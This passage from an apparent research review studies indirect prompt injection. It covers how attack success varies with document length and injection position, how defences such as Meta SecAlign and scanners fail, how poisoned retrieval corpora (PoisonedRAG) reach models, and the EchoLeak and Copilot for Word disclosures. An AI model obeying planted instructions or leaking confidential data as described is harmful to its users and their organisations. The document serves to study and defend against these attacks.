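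Almost all of Meta SecAlign's decline happened between the second and third rows of the table. The table lists no token counts, so it doesn't show at what length the protection failed or whether it failed gradually.

The last row also may not be comparable with the first two, which cover only papers. Its values for all seven conditions are identical to those in the LongPIBench column of the benchmark comparison, which is an average over papers, résumés, email and code. If the last row is that average, the rows differ in their mix of tasks as well as in length.

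The task-by-task results give ASRs for full papers alone: 1.00 without a defence, 0.56 with PromptLocate and 1.00 with Meta SecAlign. With these figures the effect of length is larger, and Meta SecAlign goes from stopping every attack to stopping none. The discrepancy therefore doesn't change the direction of the result, but it leaves the exact size uncertain, and 0.78 is not a reliable figure for Meta SecAlign's ASR on full papers.

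### Dilution and position

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. The signal that a defence relies on may be diluted, and the injected instruction's position relative to the user's request may matter.

The undefended model followed injected instructions no less often in full papers than in abstracts, so dilution can't simply mean that the model is less likely to notice them. It must weaken something that the defence needs and the attack doesn't. PromptLocate has to pick out the injected passage from many more candidates in a full paper. Meta SecAlign relies on a label at the start of the message that marks everything after it as data, and in a long paper an instruction near the end is thousands of tokens away from that label. The effect on Meta SecAlign could equally be one of position, so the two explanations are hard to separate even in theory.

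An experiment could vary position without dilution by moving the instruction within a document of constant length, or vary dilution without position by adding text while keeping the instruction equally far from the user's request. Neither experiment would show what happens inside the model.

A third possible explanation is Meta SecAlign's training. Its examples come from a general collection of tasks in which the data can be as short as the name of a dish, so a 10,000-token paper is very different from anything it was trained on. Training the same model on long contaminated documents would test this. The larger version might also perform better, and Liu and colleagues caution that their results for the 8B model may not apply to the 70B model.

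### Meta SecAlign on LongBench

Meta SecAlign can still resist attacks in long inputs. In the PISanitizer experiments, Geng and colleagues tested it against the Combined attack on six LongBench tasks of 4,000 to 20,000 tokens. The ASR was 0.00 on both summarisation tasks, 0.12 on the Wikipedia task, 0.14 on code completion, and 0.56 and 0.58 on the two question-answering tasks. For the undefended Llama model, the ASR ranged from 0.27 to 0.97 on the same tasks.

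*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used the same six datasets with different injected tasks, such as promoting a product or claiming that a service has failed. Under the Combined attack, SecAlign++ (an earlier name for Meta SecAlign's training method) had an ASR of 0.37 on news summaries and between 0.00 and 0.11 on the other five datasets. The texts may have been shorter than LongPIBench's. *PIArena* lists their average lengths as roughly 8,900 to 19,800 without naming a unit. Its figure of 706 for a single encyclopedia passage suggests that the unit is characters, which would make the texts about 2,200 to 4,900 tokens long on average.

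The two studies disagree most on question answering, where SecAlign++ had an ASR of at most 0.01. One possible reason is that the attacker's goal differed. In the PISanitizer experiments, the injected instruction supplied a wrong answer to the user's own question, so obeying it looked a lot like answering the question. PIArena's injected tasks had little to do with the question.

Another PIArena experiment supports this explanation. The researchers planted false information in the retrieved text, rather than an instruction, to make the model answer a factual question wrongly. The ASR against SecAlign++ was 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the Combined attack on the same dataset. Training a model to ignore instructions in its data doesn't train it to ignore false statements there, because the user wants it to use the information in the data.

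The attacks in LongPIBench also resemble the user's task, since the user wants a rating and the attacker asks for a particular one. This probably makes them harder to resist than an advertisement in a news summary. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta SecAlign resisted every attack on the same task when it was given only the abstract.

Automated searches are a harder test. When Geng and colleagues optimised the injected text against the models in the PISanitizer experiments, Meta SecAlign's ASR on the six LongBench tasks was 85 to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues ran a similar search against their 8B model on short instructions and succeeded in 20.7 per cent of cases. The searches had different targets and settings, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to length.

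### GPT-5 on LongBench

The PISanitizer paper also reports results for large commercial models on LongBench without any added defence. The table shows their ASR under the Combined attack, with the injected instruction at a random place in each text.

| LongBench task | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a research paper | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Questions across several documents | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
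| Summaries of government reports | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Summaries of news stories | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Code completion | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Matching a summary to a Wikipedia paragraph | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

On five of the six tasks, GPT-5 followed the injected instruction at most 13 per cent of the time. This is far lower than in LongPIBench, where the attack success rate (ASR) was rarely below 70 per cent under the authority attack. The two results differ in model, attack and task, but the studies overlap enough to compare these factors roughly.

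The Combined attack's success rate depended heavily on the model, averaging 74 per cent over the six tasks on the small Llama model, 20 per cent on GPT-4.1 and 14 per cent on GPT-5. Six of the eight models in LongPIBench's main table are small, so its overall results look worse than they would for the models most people use.

GPT-4.1 appears in both studies. Under the Combined attack, its average ASR was 0.33 on LongPIBench, including a no-attack baseline of 0.08, and 0.20 on LongBench. Most of the gap between the studies disappears when the model and type of attack are the same. The authority attack raised the LongPIBench average to 0.83, so for this model the attack made a much bigger difference than the benchmark.

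The task matters too. In code completion, GPT-5's score for correct completions fell from 0.75 to 0.24 under attack. Code as a subject probably doesn't explain this drop, because GPT-4.1 approved only 41 per cent of LongPIBench's code changes under the Combined attack, compared with 27 per cent without it. In code completion the user asks the model to continue the document, which may make it harder for the model to distinguish continuing the text from obeying instructions in it. Geng and colleagues did not test this explanation.

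GPT-5 has a low ASR on long texts but can be vulnerable on short ones. In PIArena, Geng and colleagues recorded an ASR of 70 per cent for GPT-5 on short encyclopedia passages, using the injected instruction on its own. Chen and colleagues measured ASRs from 0 to 52.6 per cent for GPT-5, depending on the benchmark.

Part of this spread comes from scoring. The LongBench test counted an attack only if the model's output began with the attacker's answer, so it would miss a response that answered the user's question first and then added the attacker's link. PIArena used a language model to judge whether the response carried out the injected task, and counted the attack even if the response also did what the user wanted. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 81 per cent of PIArena's contaminated cases and the attacker's in 70 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 51 per cent.

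GPT-5.6 has an ASR of 0.61 on LongPIBench, but these results don't show whether it is more or less resistant than GPT-5. Liu and colleagues report results for GPT-5.6 only under the authority attack, which the LongBench experiments did not include.

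## Experiments on where the instruction is placed

Meta SecAlign resisted every attack in an abstract and none in a full paper. One possible reason is the position of the injected instruction. Several researchers have studied position by moving the same instruction within a text. Their experiments build on older work about how well models find facts at different positions in a text.

### Lost in the middle

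The best-known result on fact-finding comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and gave each model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. They varied the answer's position by reordering the passages and the input's length by adding irrelevant ones. Twenty passages fitted into GPT-3.5-Turbo's context window of about 4,000 tokens, so these inputs were short by current standards.

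Accuracy was highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3 per cent of the questions correctly when it got only that passage, and 56.1 per cent when it got no passages. With 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy in the worst case was lower than with none.

Some models did not show this U-shaped curve even in 2023. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at a simpler task, looking up one value in a list of up to 300 random pairs. The smallest Llama 2 model favoured only the end of the text, while the two larger versions showed the U shape.

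All of these models are now obsolete, and a later test, *HELMET* (2024), found a different pattern. It placed a fact at six depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end, and in long inputs they often found facts in the middle more easily than at the start. Tests of newer models such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, described below, measure whether a model obeys an injected instruction, not whether it can find a fact.

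### Finding a sentence and obeying it

As with the needle test, a model can find a planted sentence without obeying it, and the sentence's position could affect finding and obeying in opposite ways. A model might easily notice the last sentence of a document but also easily recognise it as out of place, which would make the model less likely to obey it.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, measured how often agents notice an injected instruction without obeying it, and checked whether each one had read the injected text. In their tool-use tests, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the instruction in 33.2 per cent of failed attacks and ignored it in the rest. GPT-4o rejected it in only 0.7 per cent, ignored it in 81.3 per cent, and tried but failed to carry it out in 18 per cent.

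GPT-5.4 therefore found the sentence and declined to act on it in a third of its cases. A fact-finding test would have counted those cases as successes. The cases where the instruction was ignored are harder to interpret, because an agent that overlooks a sentence behaves the same way as one that notices it and disregards it without saying so.

### LongPIBench's position test

For LongPIBench, Liu and colleagues put the authority attack in three places in each type of synthetic document. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a defence. The table gives the ASR for each placement.

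| Task | Front | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.92 (introduction) | 1.00 (methodology) | 1.00 (conclusion) |
| Résumé screening | 1.00 (education) | 1.00 (work experience) | 1.00 (footnote) |
| Email summary | 0.62 (first sentence) | 0.71 (middle of the attachment) | 0.70 (last sentence) |
| Code review | 0.53 (first line) | 0.85 (middle of the code) | 0.87 (last line) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks in the middle or at the end of a document work consistently better than attacks at the front, but only code review shows a large difference. For that task, with 100 documents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the attack's success rate is about 0.43 to 0.62 at the front and 0.79 to 0.92 at the end. The gap of eight or nine points for email could be due to chance. The gap for papers is probably real but small, and the résumés can't show any effect because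 the attack always worked. None of the tasks shows the drop in the middle that *Lost in the Middle* found when models had to retrieve facts.

Each position is also in a different part of the document, so the table can't separate the effect of position from the effect of the surrounding text. In an email thread, for example, the middle position is inside an attachment, which is a different kind of text from the opening sentence. A model might give more weight to an instruction in a methodology section than to one in an introduction, wherever the section appears. An experiment could test this by reordering the sections while keeping the instruction in the same one.

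The figures for injections at the end are identical to the benchmark's main results for this model and attack, which suggests that the main results used the same placement. With injections at the front, the main table would have shown an ASR of 0.53 for code review instead of 0.87.

### Two tests from 2023

Two older studies, which used much shorter texts, also found that injections at the end did the most damage. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIPIA, a benchmark that covers questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, as well as summaries of news stories. The paper gives the texts' average length as about 1,900 but doesn't name the unit, so they average at most 1,900 tokens or so. In tests of position on four models, the ASR was highest for injections at the end, lower at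 the beginning and lowest in the middle.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, tested eight models that answered questions from web search results. They injected a second, harmless question that the same text could answer, and measured how much this reduced accuracy on the user's question:

PDR = (A − A′) / A

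A is the accuracy without the injection, A′ is the accuracy with it, and PDR stands for performance drop rate. If accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the PDR is 0.25.

For the weaker models, the damage grew as the injected question moved from the start to the middle to the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and Vicuna-33B were less sensitive to position, but their accuracy also dropped significantly when the question was at the end. This happened even though every prompt put delimiters around the search results and told the model to ignore instructions in them.

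### The same instruction in different files

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of an injection's position from the effect of its surroundings better than LongPIBench did. They kept the injected text the same and varied which file or page contained it and where it appeared there. Their attack success rate (ASR) counts only injections that the agent had read.

| Type of task | Model | Start | Middle | End |
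|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Office work in several applications | GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| Tool use | GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

The rate was highest in all three when the instruction was at the end, but in coding it was only 0.4 percentage points higher than at the start. The kind of file mattered much more there. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often in project documentation as in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", although they measured only the model's behaviour, not anything like trust inside it.

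The most effective placement differed between agents. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text from web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to text from shared documents and calendar entries. Web agents are also more vulnerable to text in some places than in others. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick came from one section of a profile page on a simulated networking site.

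Guo and colleagues checked three further factors that might explain their results:

- **Reading order.** They ran one office task 1,440 times, covering all 24 orders in which the agent could read four sources. The ASR ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 per cent depending on when the agent reached the injection, with overlapping confidence intervals.
- **File length.** Among 15 files from the coding tasks, longer files had a slightly lower ASR, but the correlation was weak (−0.34) and could easily be chance (p = 0.22).
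- **Task length.** The ASR was 23.8 per cent in coding tasks with one part and 10.7 per cent in tasks with four or five.

Longer tasks seem to have protected the agent somewhat, although a longer document made Meta SecAlign more vulnerable. These results are compatible because a task with more parts also gives the agent more of the user's work to return to after it reads the injection.

Some recent models almost never followed the instruction in any position. In coding, the ASR was 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 and zero for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 67 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates apply to one fixed wording of the instruction. GPT-5.6 followed LongPIBench's authority attack more than half the time, so its low rate here doesn't mean it resists other injections.

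### Recency, distance and format

One explanation for the results at the end is *recency*: the model gives more weight to text close to the point where it starts its answer. Another is distance from the user's request, if the request has less influence on text that is far away from it. Suppose a document has n tokens and the injected instruction comes after p of them. If the user's request comes before the document, then

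distance from the request ≈ p

distance from the answer ≈ n − p

When the request comes before a 10,000-token document, an instruction after token 9,000 is 9,000 tokens from the request and 1,000 from the answer. Moving the instruction towards the end puts it further from the request and closer to the answer, so explanations based on either distance predict more obedience at the end.

Recency and distance from the request lead to different predictions when the request comes after the document. An instruction at the end of the document is then close to both the request and the answer, so recency predicts the highest attack success rate (ASR) at the end, while distance from the request predicts it at the front. In BIPIA's questions about emails, web pages and tables, the user's question comes last, and the benchmark's overall ASR was highest for instructions at the end. This favours recency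 if the overall pattern also holds for those tasks.

Other results from 2023 suggest that models are more likely to follow the last instruction in the prompt, whoever wrote it. BIPIA's summarisation prompts don't end with a request from the user, and GPT-4 had an ASR of 0.39 on them, compared with 0.15 to 0.35 on the three question tasks. Yi and colleagues think the missing request may be the reason, though the tasks also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues found that putting the user's question after the search results generally made models harder to attack, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the exception.

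The cause of any bias towards the end is unclear. Yi and colleagues suggest that most training examples have their instructions at the end, while *Lost in the Middle* assumes that instructions commonly come at the beginning. Neither paper measured this. *Lost in the Middle* did find a U-shaped curve for facts in a model without instruction training, so that training can't be the only cause of the curve.

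The advantage of placing an injection late in a text may not extend to placing it late in a task. In *ToolHazard* (2026), injections succeeded more often when they were in later fields of a tool's response, but also when the agent met them at an earlier step. An agent that reads an instruction early has more steps left to carry it out, which could outweigh any effect of recency.

Changing an instruction's format can reverse the effect of its position. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) tested a coding assistant on ten software projects, with an instruction in each project's documentation file. When the instruction was plain text, the assistant followed it in 8 per cent of cases at the start of the file, 4 per cent in the middle and 2 per cent at the end. When it was formatted to resemble a message in a conversation, the rates were 6, 7 and 20 per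 cent. The researchers suggest that an assistant that has read most of the file mistakes a plain line near the end for more documentation. With such low rates and only ten projects, the order of the plain-text results could be due to chance, but the rise to 20 per cent is less likely to be.

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested an attack designed to plant information in an assistant's long-term memory. The models had a prompt-based defence, and the researchers had tailored the attack to it. The attack's success rate roughly followed an upside-down U as the instruction moved from the start of the document to the end. The table shows this rate for one of the two kinds of planted content.

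| Position in the document | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very beginning | 6% | 3% |
| Towards the beginning | 61% | 8% |
| Middle | 58% | 8% |
| Towards the end | 53% | 7% |
| Very end | 3% | 4% |

Kimi-K2.6 was far more vulnerable to text in the middle of the document than to text at its start or end, which recency can't explain. Position had at most a slight effect on GPT-5.5. Text at the start or end may stand out more from the document, or the defence may work better there, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

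Training against injections can also create a position effect. The earlier version of SecAlign learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found a similar shortcut in models with defensive training. When given five harmless questions in one prompt, these models were more likely to leave a question unanswered the later it appeared. Ignoring late text might lower the ASR in a test with injections at the end, but it also makes the model less useful.

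These experiments do not establish why Meta SecAlign failed on full papers. LongPIBench tested position only on an undefended model, and the results above show that a defence can change which positions are vulnerable.

Position effects are also difficult to compare across studies because the studies differ in so many other ways. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, ran 143,745 queries with 37 applications, 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of introducing them. On Llama 3, the average ASR was 32 per cent for applications from OpenAI's public collection of custom chatbots and 12 per cent for standard laboratory tasks. This 20-point gap is larger than most of the position effects above.

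### Why a scanner has to read the whole document

A defender can't treat any part of a document as safe. In LongPIBench's position test, the lowest attack success rate was 53 per cent, for injections in the first line of code. Without an attack, the same model approved only 13 per cent of code changes. A scanner that checked only the end of each document would leave the user exposed even if it caught every injection there, because injections at the front succeeded in 53 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

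A scanner can accidentally leave most of a document unchecked. One with a 512-token window covers about 4 per cent of a 12,000-token paper. If the software cuts off the rest, the scanner's result applies only to the first page or so, while the model reads the whole paper. A detection rate averaged over random positions also gives little reassurance, because the attacker chooses where to put the instruction.

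A scanner's accuracy may also depend on where the instruction is. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) tested a detector with instructions at the beginning, middle and end of the text. In all four test sets, the detector was least accurate for instructions in the middle, but its accuracy there was at most 0.45 percentage points lower than at the beginning and never fell below 96.9 per cent.

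The positions of the injections in the training data can make a much larger difference. In *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025), detectors trained on injections in only one position did well on that position and significantly worse on others. Those trained on the middle did better on other positions than those trained on the start or the end, but the researchers still recommend training on all positions. A detector trained and tested only on injections at the end could therefore score well but miss the same sentence in an introduction.

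## EchoLeak and the route through document retrieval

In most of the experiments so far, the model read the whole document. Workplace assistants often can't read everything, because a company's files and emails contain far more text than a context window holds. They search the collection for a few short passages related to the user's question and give the model only those. Developers call this *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). An injected instruction in the collection has no effect unless the search selects the passage that contains it.

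### From a staff handbook to a prompt

Suppose a company's staff handbook is 12,000 tokens long, and someone has slipped in a 30-token sentence asking AI assistants to end every answer with a pancake recipe. An employee asks how many days of holiday staff can carry over to next year. A typical system answers in four steps:

1. It cuts the handbook into passages, usually long before anyone asks a question. If each passage has 512 tokens and repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, there are 31 passages.
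2. An *embedding model* converts each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers that represents what the passage is about. It later does the same with the question.
3. The system ranks the passages by how closely their vectors match the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity, sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
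4. It puts the text of the top few passages into the prompt, together with the question.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for this example. The question's vector is (4, 3), and the system keeps the three best passages.

| Passage | Vector | Similarity | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying over holiday | (3, 4) | 0.96 | yes |
| Sick leave | (5, 0) | 0.80 | yes |
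| Parental leave | (0, 5) | 0.60 | yes |
| Parking | (−3, 4) | 0.00 | no |

The first score is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The other 27 passages score below 0.60.

The first step can cut the pancake sentence in two. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that splitting at a fixed size may break sentences and that overlap reduces the risk. If 512-token passages don't overlap, a 30-token sentence in a random place has a 29/512 chance, or about 6 per cent, of straddling a boundary. With an overlap of 128 tokens, at least one passage always contains the whole sentence.

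Overlap between passages is common. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) lists default or recommended passage sizes of 500 to 1,024 tokens for four products from Google, Microsoft and LlamaIndex, three of them with overlaps of 128 to 256 tokens. In its experiments, cutting the planted documents into overlapping 512-token passages raised the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 0.36 percentage points. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that overlap didn't measurably improve answers and made indexing more expensive, so some developers may drop it. Even without overlap, most injected instructions would still fit within a single passage.

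The second step removes nothing. The system uses the vectors only for ranking, and the model later receives the passage's original words.

Only the third step can drop the instruction. If the pancake sentence is in the parking passage, it won't affect the answer about holiday, but it will reach the model when someone asks about parking. If it is in the passage on carrying over holiday, it goes into the prompt.

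A retrieved instruction has much less text around it than it had in the full document. The pancake sentence makes up one four-hundredth of the handbook but about one fiftieth of the 1,536 tokens in the three selected passages. Retrieval reverses most of the dilution that may have weakened defences on full papers. Passages of this size also fit the inspection window of many scanners.

Many systems extend the third step with *hybrid search*, which combines vector similarity with a score for shared keywords, or with a *reranker*, a second model that re-sorts the best candidates.

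### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Anyone outside the organization can add to this material by emailing an employee. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot leak internal data. They called the vulnerability EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Ravia (2025) reports in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack required no click from the victim. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email. Copilot could then include confidential information in a web request that reached the attacker's server. Anything in its context could leak, including the chat history, documents it had fetched, and the names of the user and the organisation. In the researchers' demonstration,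 Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

Microsoft had a classifier meant to block injected instructions before they reached the model, but it did not stop this email. Ravia points out that malicious instructions are hard to pick out because emails often contain instructions meant for people, and that good training data from real attacks is scarce. Two other safeguards, against external links and against contact with unapproved websites, failed too.

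INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Microsoft's record of the vulnerability as published on 11 June 2025 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), says that the company had fully mitigated the vulnerability, users did not need to do anything, and nobody had exploited it. Microsoft could fix the flaw without its customers' help because the affected service runs on Microsoft's servers. Ravia also reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. EchoLeak is therefore evidence that this kind of attack worked on a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data to it.

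A similar attack called Shadowleak worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when the agent had access to a Gmail inbox. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that its discoverers succeeded in every repeated controlled test.

### PoisonedRAG: five texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (*PoisonedRAG*, 2024) had already measured how easily planted text reaches a model from a very large collection. They chose 100 factual questions for each of three collections and made up a wrong answer to each question. For each question, they added five short texts to the collection that matched the question and supported the wrong answer, such as a report that Tim Cook had become head of OpenAI. The system gave the five best-matching texts to the model, Google's PaLM 2.

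They also tried planting an instruction to give the wrong answer. The table shows the ASR for both.

| Collection | Texts in it | False facts | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

Five planted texts make up about two millionths of the Natural Questions collection, but the model received only five texts, of which an average of 4.8 were planted. It therefore had almost no correct information to compare the planted texts with.

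Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response, even if the response mentioned it only to reject it. Their manual check gave similar rates, but Dahal and Xiong (2026) found a larger gap in *Prevented is Not Protected*. They repeated the attack on HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge whether each response endorsed the wrong answer. With one planted text per question, 60 of 100 responses contained the wrong answer, but only 35 clearly endorsed it.

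Their study also tested a prompt-based defence, an instruction to be careful with unreliable evidence. Adding it increased the number of endorsements with one planted text from 35 to 61.

### More correct texts, fewer successful attacks

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-tested PoisonedRAG with GPT-4o-mini and a new set of questions. Its attack success rate on Natural Questions was 0.62, down from the original 0.97, and they attribute the drop mainly to the different model. They then added more texts with correct answers to the collection.

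| Attack | Original collection | More correct texts | Many more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| CorruptRAG | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Instruction tailored to the search model | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In the original collection, the search usually found only one correct text per question, which left four places for planted ones. In the expanded collections, correct texts took more of the places, and the model could weigh them against the remaining planted texts. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), held up best. It is designed to work with a single planted text per question, so it depends less on outnumbering the correct ones.

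### False facts and instructions

In the 2024 experiments, false facts worked better than instructions. In the 2025 re-test on the original Natural Questions collection, instructions worked better, with an attack success rate of 0.94 for a simple planted instruction and 0.62 for PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts. The search also found the instructions more reliably than in 2024, so the reversal doesn't prove that newer models are more likely to follow planted instructions.

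An injected instruction works because the model follows text it should use only as information. With a false fact, the model instead treats what it retrieves as true, so defences against instructions can miss a false report about Tim Cook, just as SecAlign++ often failed against false information in PIArena.

PoisonedRAG and EchoLeak differ in the harm they can do. The false facts in PoisonedRAG could make a model answer one question wrongly. EchoLeak needed an instruction, because a false statement about holidays or expenses would not have made Copilot send confidential data to a stranger. PoisonedRAG's high success rates are good evidence that planted text can reach a model, but they don't show how often an attack like EchoLeak would work.

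### Does retrieval protect the model?

Retrieval could protect a model from malicious instructions, since very little of a large collection ever reaches it. But anyone who can write to the collection can get text to the model without the user choosing or even seeing the document, so retrieval could also expose the model to attack.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that retrieval can protect against hidden instructions, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. They planted one injected instruction at a time in 11 collections of up to 8.8 million texts and asked 100 ordinary questions of each. Planted text that had not been written with the question in mind never reached the top five results. Earlier experiments that put the instruction directly into the prompt did not test whether it would be retrieved.

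The same study shows that the obstacle does little against a better-prepared attacker. A single text tailored to the question reached the top five almost every time in most collections, and usually in more than 80 per cent of cases in the two hardest. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Success depended on how closely the legitimate texts matched the question. On MS-MARCO, the fifth-best legitimate text had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. This fits Zhang and colleagues' results, where the added texts helped because they answered the question, and even ten million irrelevant documents would not have helped.

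These attackers knew the exact question and could query the embedding model, which is a lot to assume. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much the attacker knew. Five texts written to match the full question made up only 0.10 to 0.14 per cent of two scientific collections, but at least one reached the top ten results for 82 to 100 per cent of questions, depending on the search method. With hybrid search, an attacker who knew only a fifth of the significant words in a long question still succeeded in 39.5 per cent of cases. The study did not test whether a model would obey the texts.

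A pipeline with more stages filters out more attacks. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks on a product search that used a search engine, a reranker and a model that recommended three products. The attacker could edit one product's description to try to get that product recommended. About a fifth of the edited descriptions dropped out at the search stage. Plain instructions to override the model's task were affected most, because the added text made the description a poorer match for the query. They succeeded about 44 per cent of the time when the researchers guaranteed that the search would find the product, and 15 per cent when they didn't. Three attacks written with the help of a language model still succeeded in 40 to 54 per cent of cases, and one of these did better with the real search than without it.

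Hybrid search can help too, but its benefit depends on the collection. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested an attack that requires the search to return two planted documents together. In a collection of questions and answers about computer security, vector search returned both in 19 of 50 cases and hybrid search in none. When Thornton tailored the documents to hybrid search, it returned both in 20 to 44 per cent of cases. On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search made no difference, and both documents appeared in all 25 trials. *RIPRAG* (2025) measured an ASR of 0.29 for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions in a more complex system with hybrid search. Its own attack reached at least 0.49 across the datasets in such systems.

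Malicious instructions that reach the model do not always work. In Chang and colleagues' tests with an email assistant, the search always found the planted email, which was intended to make GPT-4o run harmful code. GPT-4o ran the code in 2 to 4 per cent of cases when it worked as a single agent, but in 56 to 80 per cent when several agents shared the work. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code trusted a request from another agent and never saw the original email.

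Retrieval protects well against stray instructions but poorly against someone who can guess what users will ask, because it selects text for relevance, which an attacker can imitate. Any filter that discards retrieved text by relevance alone has the same limitation. Guessing isn't very hard in a workplace, where many people ask about the same few subjects. Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, and Copilot still retrieved their email.

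The harm a hidden instruction can cause depends on what the system can access and do. Willison's commentary *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, which shares its title with Ravia's article, describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. An assistant that can only answer questions from a public encyclopedia might repeat a planted falsehood, but it has no private data to leak.

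### Copilot for Word, July 2026

Ranking offers no protection when users choose the contaminated document themselves. Håkon Måløy disclosed such a case in En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot for Word change the report a user was drafting, including its financial figures. Copilot could also copy the instructions into the new report, where they would take effect again if a colleague used that report as a source.

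Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March 2026 and tried twice to stop it. The first attempt, a new editing feature, blocked Måløy's original test, but a different test worked within days. The second, on 14 July, was an upgrade of the underlying model to GPT-5.5, but Måløy reproduced the attack a day later on the newer GPT-5.6.

Unlike EchoLeak, this vulnerability had not been fixed when it became public. Måløy described the general mechanism but withheld the text that made the attack work, arguing that organisations could not reduce a risk they did not know about. He advises users to treat outside documents as untrusted and to check both the sources they give Copilot and the documents it produces. However, users can't reliably spot hidden text by reading the sources, and they can easily miss a changed figure in a long report.

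## The same questions with short and long contexts

Retrieval cuts a large collection down to a few short passages, so the model's input contains much less harmless text than a full document would. To measure the effect of that extra text, a tester can ask the same question about a short text and a long one that contain the same answer. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), working at the chipmaker Qualcomm's AI research group, did this for 694 questions in *MINE*. They called the long versions LC-Inj-SQuAD and used the pairs to compare several defences, including their own, also called MINE.

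### From a paragraph to 4,000 words

The questions come from SQuAD, a widely used collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* had turned 900 of them into a test called Inj-SQuAD by adding instructions for phishing, advertising and propaganda. One question asks for the land area of Jacksonville. One sentence of its paragraph gives the answer, and the rest describes the city's neighbours and rivers.

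Phan and colleagues lengthened the paragraphs with GPT-5.4-mini in three steps:

1. The model copies out the sentence that contains the answer (occasionally several consecutive ones). A second request checks that this sentence is enough to answer the question.
2. The model expands the text before the sentence and the text after it to 1,500 to 2,000 words each. It must stay on the topic and not mention the answer.
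3. The original sentence goes back between the two expanded parts.

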